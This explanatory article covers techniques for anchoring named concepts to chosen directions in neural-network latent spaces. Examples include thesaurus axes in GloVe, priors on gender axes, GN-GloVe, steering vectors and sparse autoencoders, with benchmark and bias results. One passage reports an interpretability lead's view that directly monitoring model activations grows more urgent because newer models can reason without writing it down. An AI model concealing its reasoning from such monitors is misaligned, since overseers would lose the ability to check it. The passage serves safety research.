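# Placing named concepts at chosen directions in a network's latent space by regularisation

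## Why concepts land in unpredictable directions, and how a training penalty can place them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors (lists of numbers). The space of these vectors is the network's latent space, and many concepts that people can name, such as "red" or "fruit", correspond to directions in it. Ordinary training sets these directions largely by chance, so researchers who want to read a concept, or change how the network uses it, have to search for its direction after training.

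Alternatively, a designer can choose a direction for a named concept beforehand, called the concept's anchor, and add a term to the training objective that pulls examples of the concept towards it. A term like this, which shapes the network beyond its main task, is called a regulariser or penalty. Researchers have done this since at least 2018, at first with word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) and by 2026 with transformers, the architecture of large language models.

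### Directions, axes and overlap

In a layer with two numbers per input, a photograph of an apple might produce the latent vector (3, 4). A latent direction is a vector of length one. The apple vector's component along a concept's direction measures how strongly it carries that concept. To calculate the component, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. If "fruit" lies along (0.6, 0.8), the apple's fruit component is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A photograph of a hammer with latent vector (4, −3) has a fruit component of 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

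Cosine similarity divides the same sum by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. An axis is a direction in which only one entry of the vector is nonzero, such as (1, 0). In this example, the fruit direction does not lie along an axis, so neither entry alone gives the amount of fruit in a vector.

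Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can store a third concept by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If concepts A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. An input that contains only A then has a component of 1 along A and −0.5 along the other two, so a layer that discards negative values recovers A exactly. If A and B occur together, their vectors add, and the component along each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. Random directions also overlap less as the space grows, and in 4,096 dimensions two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude.

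Researchers disagree about how much real networks depend on superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons (a neuron is one numbered entry of a layer). Cammarata counts 99 to 100% of these neurons as easily interpretable after later architectural improvements, with model size and training data unchanged. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis.

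### Why the orientation is arbitrary

Consider two linear layers in a row. The first computes the latent vector h = W₁x from the input x, and the second computes the output y = W₂h. Now rotate the latent space with a rotation matrix R, and build the reverse rotation Rᵀ into the second layer. The output becomes

W₂Rᵀ · RW₁x = W₂W₁x,

because RᵀR leaves every vector as it was. In numbers: a latent vector (3, 4) and output weights (2, 1) give 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. A quarter turn makes them (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), which give 4 + 6 = 10. Whatever lay on the first axis now lies on the second, and every prediction is the same. The task loss, which depends only on predictions, is therefore the same too, and nothing in it favours one orientation over the infinitely many others.

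Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, states that when a model's loss depends on two weight matrices only through their product, rotating the latent space between them leaves the loss unchanged. Plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step, so a run that starts from a rotated copy of another run's weights ends at a rotated copy of that run's solution. The random starting weights therefore determine the direction in which a concept lands.

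Modern language models contain the symmetry in several places. *ARO* (2026) describes it for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. If the model normalises this vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root-mean-square size, then rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream together leaves the model's function exactly the same. *DSReg* (2026) adds empirical support by rotating the latent space of a trained encoder so that single entries match single factors of the scene. Readouts that used the whole vector gave the same scores before and after the rotation, to two decimals on every task. Errors fell only when a readout could use just a few entries, so the rotation made the information easier to access without changing how much the vectors contained.

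Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the step for each coordinate by that coordinate's own past gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key matrices, which determine where each head attends, differed by 56%. But Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs changes the whole training run in the same way. Adam may therefore favour solutions that line up with the axes, but it does not determine which concept goes to which axis.

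### Searching after training

Post-hoc methods look for a concept's direction in a network that has already been trained. To compute a concept activation vector (Kim et al., 2018) for "striped", a researcher collects perhaps fifty images of stripes and a larger number of random images, records their latent vectors at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary serves as the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small move in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" output. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that under fairly mild conditions the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score can still be unstable, because some images have a sensitivity of zero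 and can be counted either way. The score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the value expected by chance, in the next. Averaging over runs reduces this instability, but it doesn't fix two problems that Wenkmann and Garreau report from earlier work: the direction changes from layer to layer, and different example sets for the same concept can give vectors with low cosine similarity.

Steering vectors are used to change a model's behaviour. The usual method takes a language model's average latent vector over texts that show some trait, subtracts the average over texts that do not, and adds a multiple of the difference to the latent vectors while the model runs. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, say such methods need few examples and are easy to switch on and off, but list reliability as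 an unsolved problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of phrasing the prompts. All seven worked on average, but steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, and the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the main cause of unreliability is that the differences between paired examples point in different directions, and variation in their size matters much less.

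Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict when steering will succeed. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the examples around their two averages. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated with steering success at r = 0.76. To see why, they built artificial data in superposition, where they knew the concept's true direction. In that data, the ratio correlated with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but had almost no relation to how much the stored directions overlapped. These are correlations, and the tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions, but they suggest that much of the difficulty in steering is finding the concept's direction.

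Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea of superposition. Researchers train a second network to reconstruct the original network's latent vectors from a much larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most units at zero for any one input. Each unit has a direction, and a language model labels it after seeing the texts that activate it. Researchers don't have to name the concepts beforehand, but they can't count on finding a unit for the concept they care about.

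*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave these methods the same test, using 500 concepts in two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it. For steering, a language model judged how far the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. The combined score drops sharply if the output fails on any one of these.

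| Method in the test by Wu and colleagues | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

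The linear probe, which is built in the same way as a concept activation vector, is close to the top at detection and last at steering. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can therefore be poor for steering. The two rows for sparse autoencoders also show this difference. Choosing the unit with labelled examples closes most of the gap in detection, so poor labels were a large part of that problem, but it doesn't improve steering. Wehner and colleagues are more positive about steering and report that it tends to beat prompting. However, they drew their comparisons from many separate papers, while Wu and colleagues tested the methods on a common benchmark, so the results from Wu and colleagues deserve more weight.

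Two large laboratories have meanwhile moved away from trying to reverse-engineer trained networks completely. Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, in which one language model describes a latent vector in words and a second rebuilds the vector from the description. Lindsey does not yet consider tools that translate latent vectors into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.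 Lindsey also stresses that monitoring latent vectors directly is becoming more urgent, because newer models can work out more without writing it down.

### Breaking the tie with a penalty

Since the task loss is indifferent to orientation, even a weak extra term can settle it. The designer minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_concept,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An attraction term is a penalty that falls as examples of a concept approach their anchor. Write v for the anchor and z for an example's latent vector scaled to length one. A common form of the term is

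1 − z · v,

that is, one minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 when the example points along the anchor, 1 at a right angle and 2 when it points the opposite way. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use this form.

One step of gradient descent shows how it works. Let the anchor be (1, 0), and let an example sit 60 degrees away at (0.5, 0.866). The cosine similarity is 0.5, and so is the penalty. Because only the angle counts, the steepest way down is the part of v that is perpendicular to z:

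v − (z · v)z = (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, −0.433).

With a step size of 0.2, the vector moves to (0.65, 0.779), about 50 degrees from the anchor, where the penalty is 0.36. The strength of the pull equals the sine of the angle, so it is 0.87 at 60 degrees and only 0.17 at 10 degrees. Because the pull is weak near the anchor, the task loss can easily hold an example a few degrees away. In real training, the step changes the network's weights rather than the vector itself, so unlabelled examples that resemble the labelled ones tend to move with them.

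A repulsion term pushes representations away from a direction or a set of axes. The simplest is max(0, z · v), which is positive for any representation z within 90 degrees of the anchor direction v and zero otherwise. A step of 0.2 would move a unit vector from 60 degrees to about 70. This term does not penalise a unit vector at 120 degrees, whose component along the anchor is −0.5, although a later layer can use a negative component as well as a positive one. Squaring the component fixes this, since 0.5 and −0.5 both give a penalty of 0.25. Summing the squared penalty over several axes can keep them clear of everything except their assigned concept, and an axis kept clear this way is called a reserved dimension. Examples of the concept itself need an exemption, or an attraction strong enough to outweigh the repulsion. Neither attraction nor repulsion guarantees that the rest of the latent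 space holds no trace of the concept, so such traces, known as leakage, need a separate test.

A training objective can also fix the axes without assigning named concepts to them. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) applies the loss to the first entry of the vector, then to the first two, and so on, so the most useful information collects in the first entries. In a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions, this recovers the data's main directions of variation, in order. The axes are then unique, but the data and the objective determine what each one means, whereas an anchor lets the designer choose the meaning.

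### Where the cost begins

Wherever the rotation symmetry holds, a single anchor need not, in principle, worsen the task loss. We could take the best network that training could find without the penalty and rotate its latent space until the average direction of the concept's examples coincides with the anchor. This would change neither the task loss nor ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights.

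This argument applies to where the concept goes, not to how tightly its examples cluster. If the examples lie 30 degrees to either side of their average, the rotation still leaves a penalty of 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13, per example. Reducing the penalty further requires pulling the examples closer together, which may erase differences that the task needs. The argument also doesn't establish how easily training will reach the rotated solution.

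With several anchors, the designer also fixes the angles between concepts. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" would otherwise end up 40 degrees apart, but the designer assigns them perpendicular axes. A rotation can't make this change because it preserves angles. Two purely linear layers could, because the second can undo any invertible transformation of the first. Scaling latent vectors to length one removes this extra freedom, and weight decay penalises using it. Unit length also makes it harder to place examples that carry both concepts, because no vector can be less than 45 degrees from both of two perpendicular anchors.

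Reserving a dimension for one concept leaves fewer dimensions for the others. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, if the first axis is reserved for A, B and C must share the second, and the best arrangement is to point them in opposite directions. An input that contains both B and C then produces (0, 0), so the network loses them. When the three concepts were 120 degrees apart, B and C each still read 0.5 for the same input. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, one reserved axis is only about 0.02% of the space, so the loss should be far smaller.

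The rotational symmetry fails in layers that treat each entry separately. Many networks apply a function that sets negative entries to zero, which turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). If the vector is first rotated by a quarter turn to (4, 3), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0). *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested this on trained image classifiers by randomly rotating their latent vectors. Even after retraining, accuracy was significantly lower. However, individual neurons did not line up between independently trained networks, so the place of a concept still varied from run to run.

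Recent evidence suggests that neurons in language models are often meaningful units already. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Most had a single role or a clearly dominant one, and silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a layer of this kind, anchoring a concept to a single axis may do little more than renumber the neurons, provided that the concept would have had its own neuron anyway. If the anchor runs diagonally across many neurons, the penalty is more likely to conflict with the task.

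## Thesaurus categories on the axes of word embeddings

A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, often with 300 entries, and words with related meanings get similar vectors. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings*, Koç, Utlu and colleagues (2018) assigned each of their embedding's 300 axes a category from Roget's Thesaurus, such as GOVERNMENT, TEACHING or WARFARE, before training. Their 2020 revision added a test with human judges and more comparisons.

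### What GloVe learns from counts

The starting point was GloVe, a method that learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) used the words "ice" and "steam" to show how much meaning such counts contain. In six billion words of text, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam" as near "ice". The difference was small for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither.

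Each word i has a vector wᵢ, and a second vector w̃ᵢ for when it acts as the neighbour of another word. GloVe averages the two at the end. Training minimises the sum, over all pairs of words, of

f(Xᵢⱼ) · (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²,

where Xᵢⱼ counts how often word j occurs near word i, and the numbers bᵢ and b̃ⱼ adjust for how common each word is. Suppose two words occur together 100 times. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so if the dot product and the two adjustments add up to 4.1, the squared error is 0.25. The weight f(Xᵢⱼ) grows with the count up to a ceiling of 1, so rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, matter less.

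The vectors enter this objective only through dot products, so the rotation symmetry described earlier holds for GloVe too.

### A push that only goes up

For every word in a category's list, Koç and colleagues add a term k · g(x) to the squared error of each pair that includes the word. Here x is the word's entry on the category's axis, k is 0.1, and

g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) for x below 0.5,

g(x) = 1 / (4e · x) for x of 0.5 or more.

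The function g falls from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.046 at x = 2. The strength of the push is the steepness of the curve, which is 1 at x = 0 and 0.023 at x = 2, so a word with an entry of 2 on its axis gets a push 43 times weaker than a word at 0. A word on the wrong side, at −1, gets a push of 7.4.

Since g decreases everywhere, the term can only raise x. The GloVe error limits this increase, because an entry that grows too large makes the dot products overshoot the logarithms of the counts. When Koç and colleagues tried a g with the slower decay e^(−x), GloVe did not converge properly, and when they tried much faster decays, the upward push faded too soon to have an effect.

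The added term only pulls a category's words toward their axis. It does not push other words off that axis, so none of the 300 axes is reserved for its category.

Koç and colleagues split the tree-structured thesaurus into groups of at most 452 words. They then dropped the smallest groups and a few made up mostly of rare words, which left 300 categories. They trained on 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 287,847 words. Only 16,242 words in the vocabulary appeared in the thesaurus groups, in about two groups each, so the new term acted directly on 33,319 of roughly 90 million entries, or less than 0.04%.

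### How unlabelled words follow

The category JUDGMENT was assigned to axis 32. The values of "award", "review" and "account", which were on the category's word list, rose on that axis, as intended. So did those of "committee", "academy" and "article", which were not on the list. On the WARFARE axis, "army", "soldiers", "troops", "insurgency", "mujahideen" and "Luftwaffe" ranked near the top, although none of them were on that category's list.

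The GloVe term explains this, because it requires the vectors for "insurgency" and "battle" to have a large dot product if the words often occur near each other. Suppose the new term has raised the entry of "battle" on the WARFARE axis to 2. Raising the entry of "insurgency" by 0.5 then adds 1 to the dot product, enough to account for a co-occurrence count 2.7 times as high. The same change also improves the fit with "war", "combat" and every other labelled neighbour, so using one axis for the whole group is an efficient way to fit their counts.

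However, an axis filled in this way reflects which words occur together, and these do not always belong to the category. "Karate" is among the top words for TEACHING, probably because Wikipedia often mentions people who taught it. The words on the TASTE axis fit their category less well. The top word is "polish", which can mean refinement but in lowercase text is mostly a nationality. "Kraków", "Warsaw" and the name "Katarzyna" also rank high, as do "culture" and the names of two archaeological cultures, "Przeworsk" and "Cucuteni".

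Koç and colleagues attribute such failures to words with several senses and to very rare words. Rare words rank high on the MOTION axis, where "nektonic" comes first and the Russian town of Novokubansk is in the top ten, and on the REDUNDANCY axis, where "eusebian" comes first. The researchers had to search for these bad cases, and they describe most of the axes they inspected as similar to the good ones. But a designer who relies on a particular axis would need to inspect it, since the category's name doesn't guarantee that the highest-ranked words belong to the category.

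### Measuring whether the axes are readable

The automatic interpretability score compares each axis with SEMCAT, a separate collection of 110 word categories. For each category and number n, we take the 5n words with the highest entries on the axis, count how many belong to the category, and divide by n, expressing the result as a percentage. With n = 5, three members among the top 25 words give a score of 60. An axis's score is its highest across all categories, both ends of the axis, and all n above a chosen minimum. The embedding's score is the average over its axes. It rose from 29.23 for plain GloVe to 65.19 with a minimum of 5, and from 19.22 to 45.87 with a minimum of 10.

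This measure favours the method somewhat, because both Roget's Thesaurus and SEMCAT group words in ways that people find natural. The word-intrusion test avoids the problem by asking people directly. Each question contains four words with high entries on an axis and one with a low entry, and the judge picks out the intruder. Five judges each answered 300 questions about plain GloVe and 300 about the version with named axes, in random order. Guessing would give 60 correct answers out of 300. The judges averaged 85 for plain GloVe and 212 for the named axes, where the lowest score was 170. The test shows that the top words on an axis have something in common, but not that they match the assigned category. For example, the Polish names on the TASTE axis could well help a judge spot an intruder.

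Koç and colleagues also tried an alternative applied after training. They averaged the plain GloVe vectors of the words in each thesaurus category, then used each word's components along the 300 averages as its new coordinates.

| Measure | Plain GloVe | Named axes, set in training | Components along category averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, minimum 5 | 29.23 | 65.19 | 64.95 |
| Interpretability, minimum 10 | 19.22 | 45.87 | 54.02 |
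| Semantic analogies (%) | 78.94 | 79.96 | 12.35 |
| Syntactic analogies (%) | 64.12 | 63.52 | 19.70 |
| Word similarity (correlation) | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.252 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (%) | 72.62 | 78.31 | 77.28 |

The post-hoc coordinates are about as readable as the trained ones, and more readable on the stricter score, but they distort the relations between words. A user could still use plain GloVe for the tasks and calculate the post-hoc coordinates only for reading. Placing the categories during training has a narrower advantage because the same vectors serve both purposes, so changing a named entry directly changes the vector that the task uses.

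### Did the named axes make the vectors worse?

An analogy question such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" tests whether differences between vectors capture relations. Syntactic analogies do the same for grammatical forms. Similarity tests compare the angles between vectors with human ratings of how alike two words are. The version with named axes matched or slightly beat plain GloVe on most of these tests, including 12 of the 13 similarity datasets, but scored 0.6 points lower on syntactic analogies.

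Part of the improvement probably comes from the thesaurus itself, which contains information about meaning that plain GloVe never received. On the 110 analogy questions made up entirely of thesaurus words, accuracy rose from 77.27% to 83.64%, or seven more correct answers. On the 1,635 questions with at least one such word, it rose by only 0.3 points. Separating the effect of the placement from that of the extra information would require comparing the model with a GloVe model that used the same word groups without tying them to axes.

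The gain of nearly six points on film reviews is also doubtful. Koç and colleagues give 72.62% for plain GloVe in their main comparison, but 77.34% for vectors of the same size in their comparison of dimensions. The gain over the second figure is about one point. The safest conclusion from all these results is that regularisation at this strength did little harm to performance.

### When every axis has a name

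All 300 axes have categories, so tense, plurals and every other distinction that the thesaurus omits must share axes with the named categories. A high value on the WARFARE axis therefore suggests a connection with war but does not prove one.

The post-hoc coordinates in the table indicate roughly how much the relations between words must change to give each category its own perpendicular axis. If the 300 category averages in plain GloVe were perpendicular and equally long, switching to components along them would only rotate the space, and every analogy and similarity score would stay the same. Instead, the semantic analogy score fell from 78.94% to 12.35%. The categories must therefore overlap a great deal in ordinary training, as expected for GOVERNMENT and CHOICE, which both involve elections.

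Koç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 and 400 dimensions, with one category for each axis. Accuracy on syntactic analogies fell by about 0.6 points at every size, while accuracy on semantic analogies rose by between 0.5 and 1 point. A larger k also lowered syntactic accuracy but had little effect on semantic accuracy. These results fit the idea that named axes leave less room for grammar, but no experiment tested this by leaving some axes free. The interpretability score fell from 69.91 with 200 dimensions to 61.81 with 400, which required including smaller categories. The score hardly improved as k rose above 0.1 and stopped rising at 0.3, by which point the labelled words had already reached the top of their axes.

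### Using both ends of each axis

Because g only pushes upwards, the negative half of each axis had no assigned meaning. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) assigns a second category to that half and adds a term that pushes words downwards, so 300 axes hold 600 categories. The paper uses word2vec, which is trained to distinguish a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, and takes its categories mainly from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

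The two categories on an axis can be opposites, such as "good" and "bad", or unrelated. Unrelated pairs have the same problem as concepts B and C in the earlier two-dimensional example, whose components cancelled when both were present. Şenel and colleagues paired only lists with no words in common, which prevents a labelled word from being pushed in both directions on one axis. An unlabelled word related to both categories can still end up near zero, like a word related to neither.

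They also trained a version with male and female words at the two ends of the first axis and WordNet categories on the other 299. Its results show how the drawbacks grow with the weight of the penalty. Its interpretability scores are calculated separately for each end of an axis, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Weight of the penalty | Readability, positive end | Readability, negative end | Semantic analogies (%) | Syntactic analogies (%) | Word similarity (× 100) |
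|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain word2vec) | 12.80 | 12.88 | 79.87 | 67.63 | 60.68 |
| 0.1 | 36.88 | 38.47 | 79.07 | 66.61 | 60.62 |
| 0.2 | 41.22 | 44.79 | 78.13 | 65.17 | 59.11 |
| 1 | 54.28 | 58.50 | 73.25 | 45.58 | 48.94 |

A weight of 0.1 roughly triples readability and lowers the analogy score by about one point. At a weight of 1, syntactic analogies again lose more than semantic ones, 22 points against fewer than 7. The earlier one-way method, applied to GloVe, scored 57.49 at the positive end but only 11.38 at the negative end.

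Şenel and colleagues also tested deleting the gender axis. They measured bias as the average absolute cosine similarity between gender-neutral words and the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Deleting the axis reduced this bias considerably. Applying a post-hoc method that finds and removes a remaining gender direction then cut the remaining bias by about two thirds, from 0.047 to 0.017 at a weight of 0.1. Much of the gender information had therefore ended up in the other axes.

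The axis was still useful in combination with post-hoc removal. When plain word2vec was used to identify occupations from short biographies, the rate of correct identification differed between men and women by an average of 9.4 percentage points. Post-hoc removal alone reduced the gap to 8.7 points, and adding the gender axis reduced it to 6.6. Accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.7%, almost entirely because of the post-hoc step.

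### One named axis among a hundred

In *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019) assigned a concept to only one of 100 axes and left the rest free. They wanted a tool for social scientists, who are often interested in a single concept, such as gender or sentiment. GN-GloVe had separated gender from other information in a similar way a year earlier.

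Their model starts with a prior for each entry, a probability distribution over its likely values. Training looks for the most probable vectors given the prior and the text, which is the same as adding a penalty to the prediction error. On the gender axis, the prior for "man", "uncle" and other male words is a bell curve with variance γ centred on 1, and for female words it is centred on −1. The penalty for a male word with entry x is then (x − 1)² / (2γ). They used γ = 10⁻⁶, which gives an entry of 0.99 a penalty of 50, so the prior practically fixes the entry at 1. Unlike g, this penalty also applies to entries that are too high.

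In the strict version, the prior also holds the other 99 entries of each labelled word close to zero. "Brother" and "king" then have almost the same vector, although their meanings differ in many ways unrelated to gender. The weak version leaves those 99 entries free. A third version requires only that male and female words lie on opposite sides of zero. Some runs also used a prior that keeps neutral words such as "the" and "of" near zero, with a squared repulsion term of 50x² for each word.

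Hurtado Bodell and colleagues trained word embeddings on popular books from Project Gutenberg, on tweets and on speeches from the US Congress. They checked whether words without labels, such as "duchess", "grandson" and 200 common first names, fell on the correct side of zero. Accuracy rose with the number of labelled words. It rose much more in the weak version, where a concept's examples could differ from each other elsewhere in the vector, than in the strict version.

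The named axis generally did as well as or better than a post-hoc direction built from differences such as "man" minus "woman". The exception was gender in the Congress speeches, where the axis misplaced a group of ambiguous names, including "Madison" and "Jordan". The test counts Madison as a woman's name, but in Congress it often refers to James Madison, so the axis may have reflected how the speakers used it. But when Hurtado Bodell and colleagues used the full vectors, the same names came out as the test expected. The other 99 entries must also have contained information about gender, so the prior had not completely isolated the concept. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues propose putting priors on several dimensions for one concept to address this.

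## Gender confined to one coordinate, and what was left outside it

A concept should be easy to remove if we know where it is in the latent space. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2018) presented GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that collects gender information in the last coordinate of each word vector, so a user can drop that coordinate and keep the rest.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to counter stereotypes that embeddings pick up from text, such as a vector for "programmer" that lies closer to "male" than to "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues had already proposed a post-hoc method in 2016. It computes a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then subtracts the component along that direction from every word that is neutral by definition. Zhao and colleagues objected that this method relies on a classifier to find the neutral words, so it inherits the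 classifier's mistakes, and that it discards gender information that medicine and social science sometimes need.

### A loss with three terms

Zhao and colleagues split each vector into its last coordinate, w⁽ᵍ⁾, and all the others, w⁽ᵃ⁾. Using definitions from WordNet, they sorted the vocabulary into male words such as "father", female words such as "waitress", and neutral words. Training minimises

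J = J_G + 0.8 · J_D + 0.8 · J_E.

J_G is GloVe's own error, which fits dot products to co-occurrence counts. J_D drives male and female words to opposite ends of the last coordinate. In the version behind most of the results, it is

J_D = −|Σ_male w⁽ᵍ⁾ − Σ_female w⁽ᵍ⁾|.

This term falls without limit as the two sums move apart, so Zhao and colleagues confine every entry to the range from −1 to 1. The term pushes each gendered word equally hard whatever its entry, whereas the push towards a thesaurus axis weakens as the entry grows. Because the term uses an absolute value, either the male or the female words can take the positive end. A second version puts the male words there, with a penalty of (1 − x)² for a male word with entry x and (−1 − x)² for a female word.

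J_E is a repulsion term, and it applies only to neutral words:

J_E = Σ_neutral (v_g · w⁽ᵃ⁾)².

Here v_g is a gender direction within the other coordinates. At the start of each epoch (a pass through the training data), the program computes v_g by averaging the differences between the w⁽ᵃ⁾ parts of paired male and female words, then keeps it fixed until the next epoch. Suppose w⁽ᵃ⁾ has only two entries and v_g is (0.4, 0.6). If "nurse" is at (−0.5, 0.1), its dot product with v_g is −0.14 and its penalty is about 0.02. At (−0.3, 0.2), both are zero.

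Neither added term shrinks v_g, so "father" and "mother" can still differ in w⁽ᵃ⁾. No term keeps neutral words, or information unrelated to gender, out of the last coordinate, and "doctor" and "housekeeper" lean towards different ends of it. Zhao and colleagues accept this because a user who wants neutral vectors will drop the coordinate.

### Results on bias and on ordinary tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia and compared GN-GloVe with plain GloVe and with the post-hoc method.

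| Measure | GloVe | Post-hoc projection | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average component of job titles along "he" minus "she" | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| SemBias, correct pair chosen (%) | 80.2 | 84.1 | 97.7 |
| SemBias, pairs absent from training lists (%) | 57.5 | 25 | 75 |
| Google analogies (%) | 70.8 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| WinoBias gap (points) | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

Each SemBias question offers four word pairs. The correct answer is the pair whose words differ in gender by definition, as "he" and "she" do, such as "waiter" and "waitress". One wrong answer is a stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse". GN-GloVe's score of 97.7% depends heavily on the training lists, because 400 of the 440 questions use pairs whose words J_D had pushed apart during training. Judging by the percentages, GN-GloVe answered all 400 correctly. On the other 40 questions it got 30 right, against 23 for GloVe and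 10 for the post-hoc method. The advantage carries over to new words, but those 40 questions use only two gendered pairs.

WinoBias tests programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. In half of its sentences the pronoun fits the gender stereotype of the job, as when "he" refers to a CEO, and in the other half it goes against the stereotype. A program using GloVe vectors scored 76.2 on the first half and 46.0 on the second, a gap of 30.2 points. Switching to GN-GloVe vectors cut the gap to 20.5, and dropping their gender coordinate cut it to 16.1. The score on ordinary text barely changed, from 66.5 with GloVe to 65.9 with GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate.

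Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, repeated this experiment and measured gaps of 29.0 for GloVe, 12.0 for GN-GloVe, 10.2 for GN-GloVe without the coordinate and 19.7 for post-hoc projection. GN-GloVe had a smaller gap than post-hoc projection, the reverse of the original result. Both methods clearly narrow the gap, but it is unclear from the two experiments which narrows it more. In both experiments, GN-GloVe without the coordinate still had a gap of at least 10 points.

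Analogy scores fell slightly, by about two points. Wang and colleagues found that scores fell 2.8 points on semantic questions and 1.2 on syntactic ones, the reverse of the pattern with thesaurus axes. Dropping the coordinate afterwards did not lower either score further.

### Recovering gender from the neutral words

J_E penalises a component along one gender direction, and the first row of the table measures one along a similar direction. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether a neutral word's gender association could still be recovered from its whole vector.

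Gonen and Goldberg began with plain GloVe vectors trained on the same text as GN-GloVe. From the 50,000 most frequent words they removed those with capitals, digits or punctuation and those gendered by definition, which left 47,698. They measured each word's original bias as the component of its plain GloVe vector along "he" minus "she", and labelled the most biased words at each end "male" and "female". They then tried to recover these labels from the GN-GloVe vectors.

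The first test used k-means, which groups vectors without seeing any labels, to split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters. The clusters matched the labels for 100% of words in plain GloVe and 85.6% in GN-GloVe. Chance is about 50%. The second test used 2,500 words of each kind. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries, trained on 1,000 of these 5,000 words, correctly labelled 98.65% of the remaining 4,000 with plain GloVe and 96.53% with GN-GloVe.

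The post-hoc method, tested on a different set of vectors, did somewhat better against the classifier, whose accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88%, but not against clustering, whose accuracy fell from 99.9% to 92.5%.

Their explanation is that most words keep their earlier neighbours. "Nurse" may no longer be close to words that are female by definition, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For each word, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the word's own original bias was 0.773 in plain GloVe and 0.736 in GN-GloVe. A program that screens job applications could learn to favour either the male-leaning or the female-leaning words without using "he" or "she".

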